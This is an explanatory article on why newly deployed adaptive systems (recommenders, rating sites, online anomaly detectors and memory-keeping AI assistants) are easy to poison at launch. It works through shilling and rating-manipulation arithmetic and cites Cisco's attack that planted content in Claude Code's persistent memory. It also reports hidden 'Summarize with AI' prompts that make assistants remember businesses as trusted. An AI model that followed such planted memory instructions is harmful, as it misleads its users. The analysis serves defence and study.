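# Cold-start vulnerability in newly deployed adaptive AI systems

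## What are adaptive systems, and what is a cold start?

An adaptive AI system changes its behaviour based on inputs it has received since its operator deployed it. Its state is what it has accumulated from those inputs and acts on. For an online shop's recommendation system, the state might be customers' ratings. For a chatbot, it might be notes about its user, or the numerical weights of a model that the developer keeps retraining. A system is in a cold start when it has little or no state. The shop's recommendation system is in a cold start on opening day, and even ten years later it has a smaller one whenever the shop lists a book that nobody has rated.

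The worry about new systems is that a few false inputs make up a large share of their data, so they may be easiest to manipulate in the weeks after launch. This follows almost directly from arithmetic for some systems but is much less clear for others.

The EU's AI Act uses a related concept in its definition of an AI system, which says that such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) reproduce this definition. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), adaptiveness means self-learning that lets behaviour change during use, and a system can count as AI without it. Many AI systems are not adaptive. For example, an X-ray classifier whose weights never change after release will always treat the same image the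 same way, whatever images it has processed since. A system can also change its behaviour without learning in the usual sense. A website that sorts products by average star rating does this, and people can manipulate it, as they can a learning system, because their input changes its behaviour.

### From input to state and back

A recommender system picks films on a streaming site or products in a shop, and its inputs are what users do. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (Roy, Ding and colleagues, 2024) separates explicit feedback, such as ratings and reviews, from implicit feedback, such as clicks and browsing history. The system's state is a large table of users against items that holds both kinds of feedback.

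A reputation network relies on reports about people. On a second-hand marketplace, for example, buyers and sellers rate each other after each deal. The site can turn these ratings into scores without machine learning, and a seller with a good score attracts more buyers.

An AI agent with memory is a language model that can carry out tasks and keep notes between conversations. According to Microsoft (2026), assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT store the user's preferences, details of past projects, and explicit instructions like "always respond formally". The model's weights stay the same, but the notes change its input.

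Developers also update some models from users' feedback, such as a chatbot whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are used in the next round of training. The state is then the model's weights, which are harder to inspect than a list of notes because nobody can simply read them to see what each user contributed.

The same loop runs through all these systems. Somebody submits an input. The system accepts or rejects it; a shop might, for instance, refuse a review from an account that never bought the product. An accepted input changes the state, the state shapes what the system does next, and what the system does next shapes what people send it. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, write the updating step as

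$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t, z_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current state, $z_t$ is the input that has just arrived, and $F$ is the rule for combining them. Their simplest example is a system that estimates an average. Without the extra terms they add as a defence, the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta z_t$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much the newest input counts. With $\eta = 0.1$, a 1-star rating moves an estimate of 4 stars to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7.

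This model represents acceptance by limiting the attacker to false inputs from a permitted set. The set stands for constraints such as an outlier detector that the attacker wants to evade. A five-star rating form is a crude example, since users can't submit a rating outside its scale.

Bose and colleagues' model draws honest inputs from a fixed distribution, whatever state the system is in, so it leaves out the effect of the system's outputs on its later inputs. In real recommenders, as Roy and colleagues describe, users click on what the system shows them and those clicks go back into the data, so a biased list reinforces its own bias. For example, if a few fake ratings push a book onto the front page, real readers find it there, and their honest clicks help to keep it there. A false input could therefore still affect the system after its own weight in the average has faded, though whether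 this happens often enough to matter is an empirical question.

### Three kinds of cold start

When a whole recommender system is new, it has no ratings from which to build user profiles, and so has almost nothing on which to base a recommendation. Middleton, Alani and De Roure (2002) call this the new-system cold start in *Exploiting Synergy Between Ontologies and Recommender Systems*.

An old system can also have a cold start when a new user, item or topic appears. A system with millions of ratings may have none for a film released that morning. An assistant with two years of notes about its user's job may have none about the house the user has just decided to buy.

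The remaining kind concerns trust. Even an established system that takes reports from the public needs a rule for how much to trust each person who sends them, and a newcomer has no track record. If a streaming site misjudges a newcomer's tastes, that person gets bad suggestions, but if it misjudges their honesty, everyone else may get them. The problem persists as the system ages because new participants join every day, and an attacker who loses one account can come back as a newcomer.

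### Scarcity as a problem of accuracy

Researchers first studied cold start because it made predictions bad. In *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002) defined the problem as recommending items that nobody in the community had yet rated. They worked with film ratings from 943 people, held back every rating for 331 of the 1,682 films, and tested how well different methods could predict who had watched those films and who had liked them. Their own method used the cast list in place of the missing ratings, on the idea that someone who watches other films with the same actors may want to watch this one.

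Middleton and colleagues applied a similar remedy to a system that recommended research papers, building each user's starting profile from that user's own publications. They also pointed out that a cold start can perpetuate itself, because poor early recommendations drive users away, and without users the system never gathers the data that would improve it.

The ratings in this work are sincere, but there are too few of them. The shortage that makes an estimate unreliable also makes it easy to manipulate. Ten false ratings make up five sixths of the record when there are two honest ones, but only about half a percent when there are two thousand. The fear of losing early users makes the problem worse, because it gives an operator a reason to let the system respond strongly to the first few ratings it gets. This improves accuracy if the first users are honest, but it also gives false ratings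 more influence if they are not.

Still, being inaccurate and being easy to manipulate are separate properties. A new online bookshop could show everyone the national bestseller list until it had collected a thousand ratings. During that time, its recommendations would be poorly matched to individual readers, but false ratings would not change them.

This is also why the cut-offs in the accuracy literature do not transfer to security. *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Recommender System* (2023) counts a user as cold if their history has at most ten items, though it says a universal definition is hard to give. Middleton and colleagues mention an earlier system that recommended web links from newsgroups and ignored any group with fewer than 20 links. Schein and colleagues found that one standard method struggled with people who had rated fewer than 40 films. These numbers mark where predictions get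 poor. A cut-off for security must also take into account how many false inputs an attacker can submit and how large a shift in behaviour would count as harm.

### Poisoning, and attacks that leave nothing behind

Poisoning means supplying false or malicious inputs so that they enter the system's state and alter its later behaviour. Many other attacks on AI systems leave that state unchanged. In evasion, for example, the attacker disguises one input to get one wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, illustrates evasion with a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service as part of an unemployment fraud. One of its examples of poisoning is a campaign in which attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to corrupt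 its spam filter, so that other malicious emails would get through afterwards.

Vassilev and colleagues reserve the word "poisoning" for attacks on training, which is too narrow for agents with memory because a false input can persist there without any training. Microsoft uses "memory poisoning" for cases where an outsider gets unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory, and the assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences. For cold start, it matters whether the input stays in the system's state, but it makes little difference whether it is stored as a changed weight or a line of text.

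OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), published by a software security non-profit, describes a case in which one malicious input can have lasting effects. Researchers at Cisco attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the attack, a developer copies a code repository, the agent offers to install the required packages, and the developer agrees. The malicious content then reaches the agent's persistent memory and global settings, where it can affect other projects and later sessions, even after a reboot. After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic stopped loading user memories into the system prompt, the high-priority instructions that the model receives. This removed the specific route the researchers had found.

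A single input can affect the current answer and also poison what the system stores. For example, hidden text on a web page might tell an assistant to praise a product in its current answer and to store the praise for next time. Only the stored praise is poisoning, and only it can make the timing of the attack matter months later.

### The attacker

The relevant attacker is an ordinary participant who can rate, report, chat or publish a web page like anyone else. They have a limited number of inputs or accounts and cannot see or change the system's internals. Vassilev and colleagues call this a black-box attack, the most practical kind because it needs only the interfaces that everybody uses.

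They also say that poisoning is hard to do in practice because it requires some control over training. Adaptive systems are the exception, because their operators give every user a little of that control. In the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list, the attackers acted after release and relied on the system to keep updating.

Such attackers need not be criminals or especially skilled. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts from 31 real businesses that tried to make AI assistants remember the company as a trusted source. The businesses hid these prompts behind buttons such as "Summarize with AI", which anyone could build with free software. This is good evidence that ordinary outsiders try this, but weaker evidence about how often it works, because Microsoft counted attempts and reports that their success varied between assistants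 and over time.

Bose and colleagues assume a much stronger opponent, who watches the whole learning process and picks each false input in response, because they want guarantees that hold in the worst case. More important here, they also fix the attacker's share of the inputs, so every input has the same chance of being false, early or late. An ordinary participant instead has a fixed number of inputs. A hundred false ratings are a large share of the first day's traffic but a tiny share of a busy day's traffic two years later. Much of the intuition that launches are dangerous depends on this difference, and it weakens if attackers can add more false inputs as the system grows, for instance by opening more false accounts.

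### Two claims that can come apart

The idea that adaptive systems are easiest to manipulate at launch contains two claims. The first is that early inputs affect the system more, so the same false input shifts its behaviour further in its first week than in its second year. The second is that the effect lasts, so much of the early shift remains even after many honest inputs.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay seems to illustrate both claims, but it isn't enough to establish either. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016, where it learned from its conversations in real time, and users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, as Vassilev and colleagues recount. Nobody ran the same campaign against a version of Tay with a year of ordinary conversation behind it, so we have nothing to compare its first day with. Microsoft also took Tay offline at once, so we don't know whether conversations with better-behaved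 users would have diluted the abuse.

Either claim can hold without the other. If a site shows the plain average of all ratings, the first false rating moves the average a lot, but after a thousand honest ones it counts for about a thousandth of the total, no more than any other rating. Early inputs move that system more, but their effect does not last unless the early average changed who later left ratings. If an agent stores an instruction and follows it until somebody deletes it, a false instruction lasts, but one added on day 400 may work just as well as one added on day one.

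Both can fail. In the averaging rule above, with $\eta$ fixed at 0.1, each new input gets a tenth of the weight, however old the system is. About 35 percent of its effect remains after ten more inputs, and about half a percent after fifty.

If early inputs move the system more but their effect fades, an operator can largely wait the problem out, provided nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. If the effect lasts but early inputs move the system no more than later ones, the launch needs no more guarding than any other week. The case for treating a launch as especially dangerous is strongest when early inputs move the system more and the effect lasts, because an attacker can then make a lasting change with less input than it would take later.

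## Why does one false input count for more when data is scarce?

Take a shop that shows the plain average of each product's star ratings. A product has $n$ honest ratings with mean $u$, and its seller wants to raise the average to a target $t$ by adding $k$ fake ratings of $x$ stars each. Once the fakes are in, the average is

$$\frac{nu + kx}{n + k}$$

Setting this equal to $t$ and solving for $k$ gives

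$$k = \frac{n(t-u)}{x-t}$$

Suppose the honest ratings average 3 stars and a seller wants to raise the average to 4 with fake 5-star ratings. The seller needs as many fakes as there are honest ratings ($k = n$), which means 5 fakes if there are 5 honest ratings and 500 if there are 500. The first fake raises the average by a third of a star when there are 5 honest ratings and by 0.004 stars when there are 500.

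The number of fakes needed also depends on how much the seller wants to raise the average. No fake can exceed 5 stars, so each one raises the average less as it nears 5. If honest ratings average 3.0, reaching 4.5 takes three fakes per honest rating, and no number of fakes will reach exactly 5. Small increases take few fakes even for an old product. Raising the average of 500 honest ratings from 3.0 to 3.1 takes only 27 fakes, which might be enough to overtake a rival on a sorted page.

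The number of fakes needed grows in proportion to $n$, but rearranging the formula shows that their share of all ratings stays fixed at $(t-u)/(x-u)$. In the 3-to-4 example that share is half, whether the product has ten ratings or ten thousand. Scarcity therefore helps a seller only if their supply of fakes does not grow as fast as the honest ratings.

### What a prior changes

A prior is a starting estimate that counts as if it came from a fixed number of earlier observations. If the shop gives every product a prior worth $m$ ratings, and its mean happens to equal the honest mean $u$, then $n$ becomes $n + m$:

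$$k = \frac{(n+m)(t-u)}{x-t}$$

With a prior of $m = 20$, moving the average of 5 honest ratings from 3 to 4 stars takes 25 fakes instead of 5, which is five times as many. Moving the average of 500 honest ratings takes 520 fakes instead of 500, which is 4 percent more. The prior matters most for a product with no ratings, where a single fake would otherwise set the average to 5.

Jøsang and Haller (2007), in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, build a prior into a scoring rule for online markets. Their score for each rating level $i$ is

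$$S_i = \frac{R_i + C a_i}{C + N}$$

Here $R_i$ is the number of ratings at that level and $N$ is the total number of ratings. The base rate $a_i$ is the share of ratings expected at that level before any arrive, and $C$ is the weight of the prior. They usually set $C = 2$, which gives little protection against an attacker. On a five-star scale with equal base rates, this prior is equivalent to two ratings with a mean of 3 stars, so the seller with 5 honest ratings to overcome needs 7 fake ratings instead of 5.

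A larger $C$ offers more protection, but it also reduces the influence of honest ratings. Jøsang and Haller give the example of a rule with a hundred possible outcomes and $C = 100$. Even after a hundred observations, all of the same outcome, the estimated probability of that outcome would be only about one half. An operator who uses a prior as a safeguard has to accept some slowing of the response to honest ratings. The prior's mean also matters. If the shop starts every product at 4 stars, the seller of a bad product begins at the target rating without faking anything.

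### A detector with a moving centre

On a rating site, the limits on a fake rating are fixed. Some systems decide which inputs to accept by comparing them with earlier inputs, so an attacker can gradually shift the limits too. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) analysed a simple system of this kind, which looks for attacks in network traffic. The detector turns each request to a web server into a point, based on the short byte sequences in the request, and uses the mean of all the points as its centre. It flags any new point more than a distance $r$ from the centre, accepts the rest, and updates the centre with each accepted point.

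The attacker has an exploit, a request that would break into the server, but it lies outside the radius. The attacker plans to send harmless-looking requests that move the centre towards the exploit until the detector accepts it. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state. They think this is realistic because someone who can eavesdrop on the same traffic can build nearly the same model.

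The detector throws away any point beyond $r$, so the attacker does best by placing each point exactly at the edge, in the direction of the exploit. Suppose the detector starts with $n$ honest points and keeps everything. When attack point number $i$ arrives, the record grows to $n + i$ points, and the centre becomes

$$c_i = c_{i-1} + \frac{x_i - c_{i-1}}{n+i}$$

The distance between $x_i$ and the old centre is at most $r$, so the centre moves by at most $r/(n+i)$. The accepted region moves with it, which lets the attacker place the next point slightly further out. Adding up the steps gives

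$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i}\right) \le r \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The inequality holds because each fraction is smaller than the area under $1/y$ over the unit interval ending at its denominator. Kloft and Laskov reach the same bound, expressed as a number of radii.

Solving for $i$ shows that the attacker needs at least $n(e^D - 1)$ points to move the centre by $D$ radii. With 250 honest points at the start, that means about 430 points for one radius, 1,600 for two and 4,800 for three. The number grows exponentially with distance but, as with star ratings, only in proportion to $n$, so starting with ten times as many honest points means the attacker needs ten times as many points.

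Now suppose the detector holds a fixed number of points, $n$, and drops an old one whenever it accepts a new one. In the simplest version, it removes one point's worth of weight at the current centre. Each attack point then moves the centre by up to $r/n$, however many came before it, and $i$ points move it by up to $ri/n$. Moving the centre three radii now takes 750 points instead of 4,800.

Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, and dropping the oldest is similarly weak. Kloft and Laskov also simulated dropping the stored point closest to the new one. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, although keeping the stored points varied ought to make this rule harder to exploit. With high-dimensional data, the centre moved faster than under the simplest rule.

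They then tested this last version on real web traffic from a German research institute, with 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing. Each run started with 250 normal requests, and after that the attacker supplied all the traffic. The attacks succeeded after overwriting 2 to 35 percent of the initial number of points, or roughly 5 to 88 requests.

Keeping all the data would have made little difference here. When $i$ is small compared with $n$, $\ln(1 + i/n)$ and $i/n$ are nearly equal, and these exploits looked enough like normal traffic that the centre didn't have to move far. The exponential growth in the number of attack points needed protects only against exploits that look very unusual.

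The test shows that the attack is practical, but it used only one starting size, so the evidence that a longer history makes the attack harder comes from the derivation. The derivation assumes that the first $n$ points are honest. That assumption is least safe at launch, when the attacker may be among the first to send data.

### Why forgetting limits the protection that age gives

When a detector drops old points, the $n$ in $ri/n$ is the number of points it keeps in memory. Once the memory is full, $n$ stops growing, so more legitimate traffic adds no protection.

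Gradual forgetting has the same effect. Jøsang and Haller multiply the accumulated ratings by a longevity factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, at the end of each period, and then add the new ones. If $q$ ratings arrive per period, the total weight levels off at

$$\frac{q}{1-\lambda}$$

With 10 ratings a month and $\lambda = 0.9$, the total weight of a product's ratings can't exceed 100, and it reaches 90 percent of that limit in the first two years. After that, about 100 fake 5-star ratings in one month would raise a 3-star product to 4 stars, whether it had been on sale for three years or twenty.

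The fixed-rate averaging rule of Bose and colleagues discounts old ratings even faster. With a learning rate of 0.1, seven 5-star ratings in a row raise an estimate from 3 stars to just above 4, however old the estimate is.

Operators have good reasons to discard old data. Network traffic changes with the time of day and with the applications people run, and a seller who was reliable two years ago may not be now. A detector that kept everything would be very hard to poison after ten years, but it would also adjust very slowly to a real change in normal traffic. Kloft and Laskov say this defeats the main purpose of learning online. They suggest a large but limited memory as a compromise. This slows the attack, though the effort required still rises only in proportion to how far the attacker wants to shift the detector.

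### When honest traffic keeps arriving

In the calculations so far, no honest requests arrived during the attack. Kloft and Laskov also work out what happens when each new point comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$ and from an honest user otherwise. Suppose the attacker has already moved the centre by $D$ radii. The next attack point pushes it out by another $1/n$ of a radius, while an honest point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, so the expected displacement can never exceed

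$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker with 5 percent of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii, and one with 20 percent can move it by at most 0.25 radii, however long the attack lasts. The memory size $n$ affects how quickly the centre approaches this limit, but doesn't change the limit.

For the 20 exploits, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic. They checked the figure for the most demanding exploit by simulation, in which the attack succeeded with 16 percent of the traffic and failed with 14 percent.

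The size of the record no longer matters here, but a new service can still be easy to poison because few people use it. The attacker's share of the traffic depends on how many requests other people send. Someone who sends 100 requests a day supplies 17 percent of the traffic if there are 500 honest requests, which is enough for any of the 20 exploits, but only 1 percent if there are 10,000, which is enough for none. Filling the service's memory with clean data before launch does not remove this danger, and an old service that has lost most of its users faces it too.

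The limit also depends on the detector accepting every honest point. In practice, a detector whose centre has moved will start to reject some of them, which weakens their pull on the centre back towards normal. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that stops the learning when the false alarm rate gets too high.

### Medians need an honest majority

If nothing limits the size of an input, one false report can shift the mean by any amount. Suppose five customers report that a delivery took 3 days and a competitor reports 1,000. The mean rises to 169 days, but the median, the middle value once the reports are in order, stays at 3.

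Statisticians measure this kind of resistance with the breakdown point, a notion that Davies and Gather (2005) trace to Hampel's work in 1968 and 1971. It is the largest fraction of the data that someone can replace with arbitrary values without being able to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives it as 0 for the mean and

$$\frac{1}{n}\left\lfloor\frac{n-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

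for the median, where the brackets mean rounding down. No other estimator can do better if it has the natural property that adding a constant to every data point adds the same constant to the estimate. For 500 data points, the median's breakdown point is 249/500, or just under half. For five it is 2/5, and for one or two it is zero, so the very first reports get no protection from a median.

Even above that size, the number of fakes the median can withstand again depends on how much honest data there is. If a product has five honest ratings of 3 stars, four fake 5s leave the median at 3. A fifth raises it to 4 and a sixth to 5. Against 500 honest 3s, the seller would need 501 fakes to reach 5. Honest ratings must be the majority for that one product, so a million honest customers elsewhere on the site don't help. On the day a product goes on sale, six friends of the seller may well outnumber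 the real buyers.

Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion", and star ratings show why. Suppose the honest ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Two fake 5s, only two sevenths of the new total, move the median from 3 to 4 but the mean only to about 3.6. When the scale already rules out extreme values, fake ratings can move a median more than a mean, especially if there are few honest ratings and they disagree.

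### What a certificate can guarantee

Bounds like these usually cover one attack on one system. Bose and colleagues wanted a certificate, meaning a proven upper limit on the harm from any strategy, even an adaptive one. Their method assigns a number $V(\theta)$ to every state $\theta$ the system could be in. They then look for a limit $B$ such that, for every state and every false input the attacker might choose,

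$$\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[V(\theta')] - V(\theta) \le B$$

where $\ell(\theta)$ is the harm done in the current state and $\theta'$ is the state after the next update. When they add this up over many updates, the $V$ terms cancel except for the first and the last. Those two matter less and less as time goes on, so the average harm per update can't exceed $B$ in the long run. Any choice of $V$ gives a valid limit, and the work lies in finding one that makes $B$ small.

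Bose and colleagues computed such limits for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. In tests on images with 1 to 5 percent of the data poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than the computed limit. They also applied the method to a simple linear model that predicts how people will rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness. They left deep learning to future work.

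The guarantee is of little use for launches because it limits an average over unlimited time, which one disastrous first week doesn't affect. An operator could use it to choose a safer learning rate, but not to work out how many users they can safely admit in the first month.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) comes closer to describing the ordinary attacker with a fixed budget. In its setting, a model learns a series of tasks, and an attacker can poison a limited number of them by a limited amount each time. The paper also notes that practical defences such as adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks, generally lack formal guarantees. Neural networks trained by gradient descent do not average their data the way a rating site does, so one cannot work out how hard they are to poison by counting honest inputs.

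## Are new products and new users easier to manipulate in recommender systems?

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the ratings or clicks of other people. Anyone who opens an account can influence these predictions. In a shilling attack, an attacker adds fake user profiles to promote or demote a chosen item.

The classic version works from user to user. To predict how a user $u$ would rate an item $i$, the system compares $u$ with everyone who has already rated $i$. The similarity $w_{u,v}$ between $u$ and another user $v$ is a correlation, which is high when the two tend to rate the same items above or below their own averages. The system keeps the $k$ most similar people, the "nearest neighbours", and combines their ratings:

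$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $\bar r_u$ is the user's average rating, $r_{v,i}$ is the neighbour's rating of the item, and $\bar r_v$ is the neighbour's average rating. Subtracting $\bar r_v$ corrects for neighbours who rate generously or harshly.

New items are vulnerable because only profiles that have rated an item can be neighbours. Suppose the system uses 20 neighbours and an attacker adds 100 fake profiles that all give a film 5 stars. If seven real people have rated the film, at least 13 of the 20 neighbours will be fake, as long as enough fakes resemble the user. If no real person has rated it, all 20 will be. A film with 2,000 real ratings has enough real people to fill all 20 places, so fakes have to resemble the user more closely than real raters do to take any of them.

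For example, suppose a user's average rating is 3.4, and fake profiles that average 3.6 give a film 5 stars. If every neighbour is fake, the user's predicted rating is 3.4 + (5 − 3.6) = 4.8. If half the neighbours are equally similar real people who rated the film one star below their own averages, the prediction falls to 3.6, and the film probably won't make the user's recommendation list.

### Lam and Riedl's experiments

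Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested this on 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, their research group's film recommendation site. They picked 22 target films with 0 to 2,654 ratings each, and ten of these films had fewer than 50. They then added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, who gave the targets either the highest or lowest possible rating.

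The fake users also rated every other film to overlap with as many real users as possible. Uninformed fakes gave random ratings around the site's overall average of 3.6. Informed fakes gave random ratings around each film's own average, which MovieLens published, so they looked more like typical users.

Before the attack, a user's top 40 recommendations contained an average of 0.57 target films. When 100 informed fake users, only about 1.3 percent of all users, promoted those films, the average rose by 1,918 percent, to about 11.5. A skeptical reviewer suggested that using only 20 neighbours made the system easy to take over, so Lam and Riedl repeated some of the tests with 500. The differences were very small, and the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack.

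They also attacked item-to-item filtering, which finds items similar to $i$ and averages the user's own ratings of them:

$$p_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_j s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_j |s_{i,j}|}$$

Fake profiles can change the similarities $s_{i,j}$ between items but not a user's own ratings $r_{u,j}$. The same 100 informed fakes raised the average number of target films in a top-40 list by 117 percent, from 0.24 to about 0.5. The results were also erratic. When 100 uninformed fakes gave the targets the lowest rating to push them down, the average rose by 333 percent, which Lam and Riedl could not fully explain.

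In user-to-user filtering, films with fewer ratings gained more places in top-40 lists under the attack with 100 informed fakes. The number of ratings accounted for about 87 percent of the variation between films (r² = 0.874). Item-to-item filtering showed no such relationship. In both systems, the number of ratings correlated poorly with how far the predicted rating moved.

This difference between lists and predictions may arise because films compete for places on a list. Only films with predictions near the top of the scale make a top-40 list drawn from 3,404 films. If fakes raise a well-known film's prediction from 3.2 to 4.2 stars, it may still miss the list, while a film whose neighbours are all fake can go straight onto it.

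Lam and Riedl concluded that new and obscure items are especially vulnerable to manipulation, particularly in user-to-user filtering, and advised operators to get early ratings for them from trusted sources such as professional critics. The advice is reasonable, but the finding behind it comes from 22 films on one site, and only one of those films had no ratings.

Item-to-item filtering also proved easier to manipulate than it had seemed. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) tested an attack aimed at horror fans rather than all users. Fake users gave top ratings to the target film and to well-known horror films such as *Alien* and *Psycho*, and the lowest rating to everything else. This made the target look similar to films that horror fans had already rated highly, so the fans' own ratings pushed it up their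 recommendation lists. The attack worked far better on those fans than on users in general. The paper used 50 target films chosen to match the overall spread of ratings and did not report whether the rarer ones moved further.

### Rarely rated items in later attacks

Experiments that compare rare items with others have had mixed results, but the idea that new items are easy targets has persisted. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020), for example, describes shilling as potentially "highly effective for cold items".

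*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) covers recommenders that treat users and items as a network and follow random paths through it. It compares randomly chosen targets with targets that had at most five ratings. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares Amazon books at different levels of popularity, using only ten fake users among roughly 11,000 real ones. The fake users interact with both the target and a "trigger" item that is easier to promote, so the system learns to associate the two.

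The table shows the percentage of users whose recommendations included the target before and after the attack. The recommendation lists had 10 items in the first two rows and 20 in the third.

| Data and number of fakes | Comparison items | Rarely rated items |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon videos, fakes equal to 1% of users | Random items: 0.19 → 6.25 | At most 5 ratings: 0.01 → 5.76 |
| MovieLens films, fakes equal to 1% of users | Random items: 0.22 → 0.69 | At most 5 ratings: 0 → 0.42 |
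| Amazon books, fakes equal to 0.1% of users | Most popular 5%: 0.67 → 0.97 | Least popular half: 0 → 0.15 |

In the first row, the rare videos' presence rose about 580-fold and the random videos' about 33-fold. Most of this difference comes from the starting point, because rare videos were on almost nobody's list before the attack and even a small gain is a large multiple. The rare videos gained slightly fewer percentage points than the random videos and ended up on slightly fewer lists, so the larger multiple is not strong evidence that rare items are easier to promote.

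The comparison is also weaker than it looks because the Amazon video data has only about 4.5 ratings per item, so many of the "random" videos must have been rarely rated too.

The least popular half of the books gained less than the most popular 5 percent in all three recommenders that Mao and colleagues attacked. Mao and colleagues had removed items with fewer than five interactions, so even the least popular books were not brand new.

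Simple attacks did even worse at promoting rare items. In the MovieLens data, fake users with randomly chosen ratings raised randomly chosen films a little but never got a rare film onto anyone's list, even when the fakes equalled 5 percent of users. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a similar result for recommenders built on neural networks. In one of its datasets, the largest attack with random profiles put randomly chosen items on 0.78 percent of users' lists and unpopular items on 0.25 percent.

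A few ratings easily move a new product's average, but many recommenders don't rank by averages, which probably explains this result. A shop that sorts by average stars will put a book with ten fake 5-star ratings above one with a thousand genuine ratings averaging 4.5. The recommenders that Mao and colleagues attacked learn from clicks and purchases, where more interactions are evidence that more people want the item. Ten fake purchases are a lot for an unknown book, but it still has far fewer purchases than a bestseller.

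An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore easily change a new item's rank if the system ranks by average opinion. If the system ranks by accumulated demand, the same attacker may find a new item harder to move than a moderately popular one.

### Sparse systems and very small attacks

The difference between the first two rows of the table also matters for a newly launched system, which has little data. When the number of fake users equaled 1 percent of users, the attack put random targets on 6.25 percent of lists in the video data but only 0.69 percent in the film data. The 2018 paper suggests that sparse data makes it easier to invent users who resemble many real ones.

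Comparing the number of fake users with the number of ratings per item supports the same conclusion. In the video data, one percent of users meant about 51 fakes, 11 times the number of ratings an average video had. In the film data, it meant about 9 fakes, while an average film had 59 ratings. A newly opened service looks more like the video data, with few ratings for anything. Still, the two datasets differ in many other ways, and neither compares the same system when it was new and when it was older.

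A single fake user can have a large effect on a recommender with small, sparse data. Huang and Li (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, designed one fake profile with up to 50 interactions and tested it on seven recommenders and three datasets. It usually had at least half the effect of the best attack that used 50 profiles.

Huang and Li tested an attack that used a single fake profile. One of their datasets covered home improvement products, with 1,208 users and about 3.3 interactions per product. Against one neural recommender, the attack put the target product on the 50-item lists of 64 percent of users. Against another recommender trained on the same data, the figure was only 0.7 percent, so the choice of algorithm clearly matters a great deal. Huang and Li attacked five random items per dataset, so their results can't show whether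 rare items were easier to manipulate.

Their attacker could see the full history of who rated what. A new site has little history, which might give it some protection. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data*, show how an attacker can get around much of that protection. They trained an attack on public data from the review site Yelp, then adapted it to other sites using at most 10 percent of each site's data. On a film site with 780 users, 50 fake profiles put the target film on 49 to 97 percent of 50-item recommendation lists, depending on the recommender. That is a heavy attack, with about one fake profile for every 16 real users, but a new site might have only 780 users.

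Zeng and colleagues also varied the item from which the attacker starts collecting the site's data. Starting from a "long-tail" item, which they define as one with at most three interactions, worked much worse than starting from a popular one, because so few users connect it to other items. Scarce data can therefore hinder an attacker too, because although there are fewer real users to outnumber, there are also fewer to imitate.

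### Attacks through the seller's own description

Collaborative filtering cannot recommend an item that nobody has rated, so operators usually judge new items by their text and images. This makes fake accounts less useful, but the seller normally supplies both the text and the images and could manipulate those instead.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, measured what a seller can gain on a short-video platform by changing a new video's cover or title. They used data on 19,738 videos and 100,000 users, and made 1,000 videos "new" by hiding all their viewing data. They then attacked 300 of these without changing the video itself. An edit could add a caption or sticker to the cover, change its colours, crop it, or add three popular hashtags to the title.

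The best edits found raised a new video by 32 percentile points in the rankings of users who had shown no special interest in its subject, moving it past about 6,300 other videos in the catalogue. The share of those users who had it in their top 500 rose from 1.5 to 15.2 percent.

The captions did not need to suit the audience. When Wang and colleagues ran the same search with random words, the videos still rose by almost 26 points. Most of the gain came from finding visible changes that the model rewarded too much.

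The attacker in these tests could try up to 200 edits per video and see how a sample of users' rankings changed, which real creators can rarely do. But edits chosen using a substitute model, without any access to the real one, still gained 24 points. The simulated platform also compressed and resized every upload. This almost completely defeated an attack that made tiny changes to individual pixels, but ordinary captions and hashtags survived.

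Wang and colleagues write that new items "have no interactions to poison". This is true when a platform ranks a video before anyone has watched it, but an attacker with fake accounts can supply the first interactions, as Lam and Riedl's attacker did for the film with no ratings. An attacker can also combine the two attacks.

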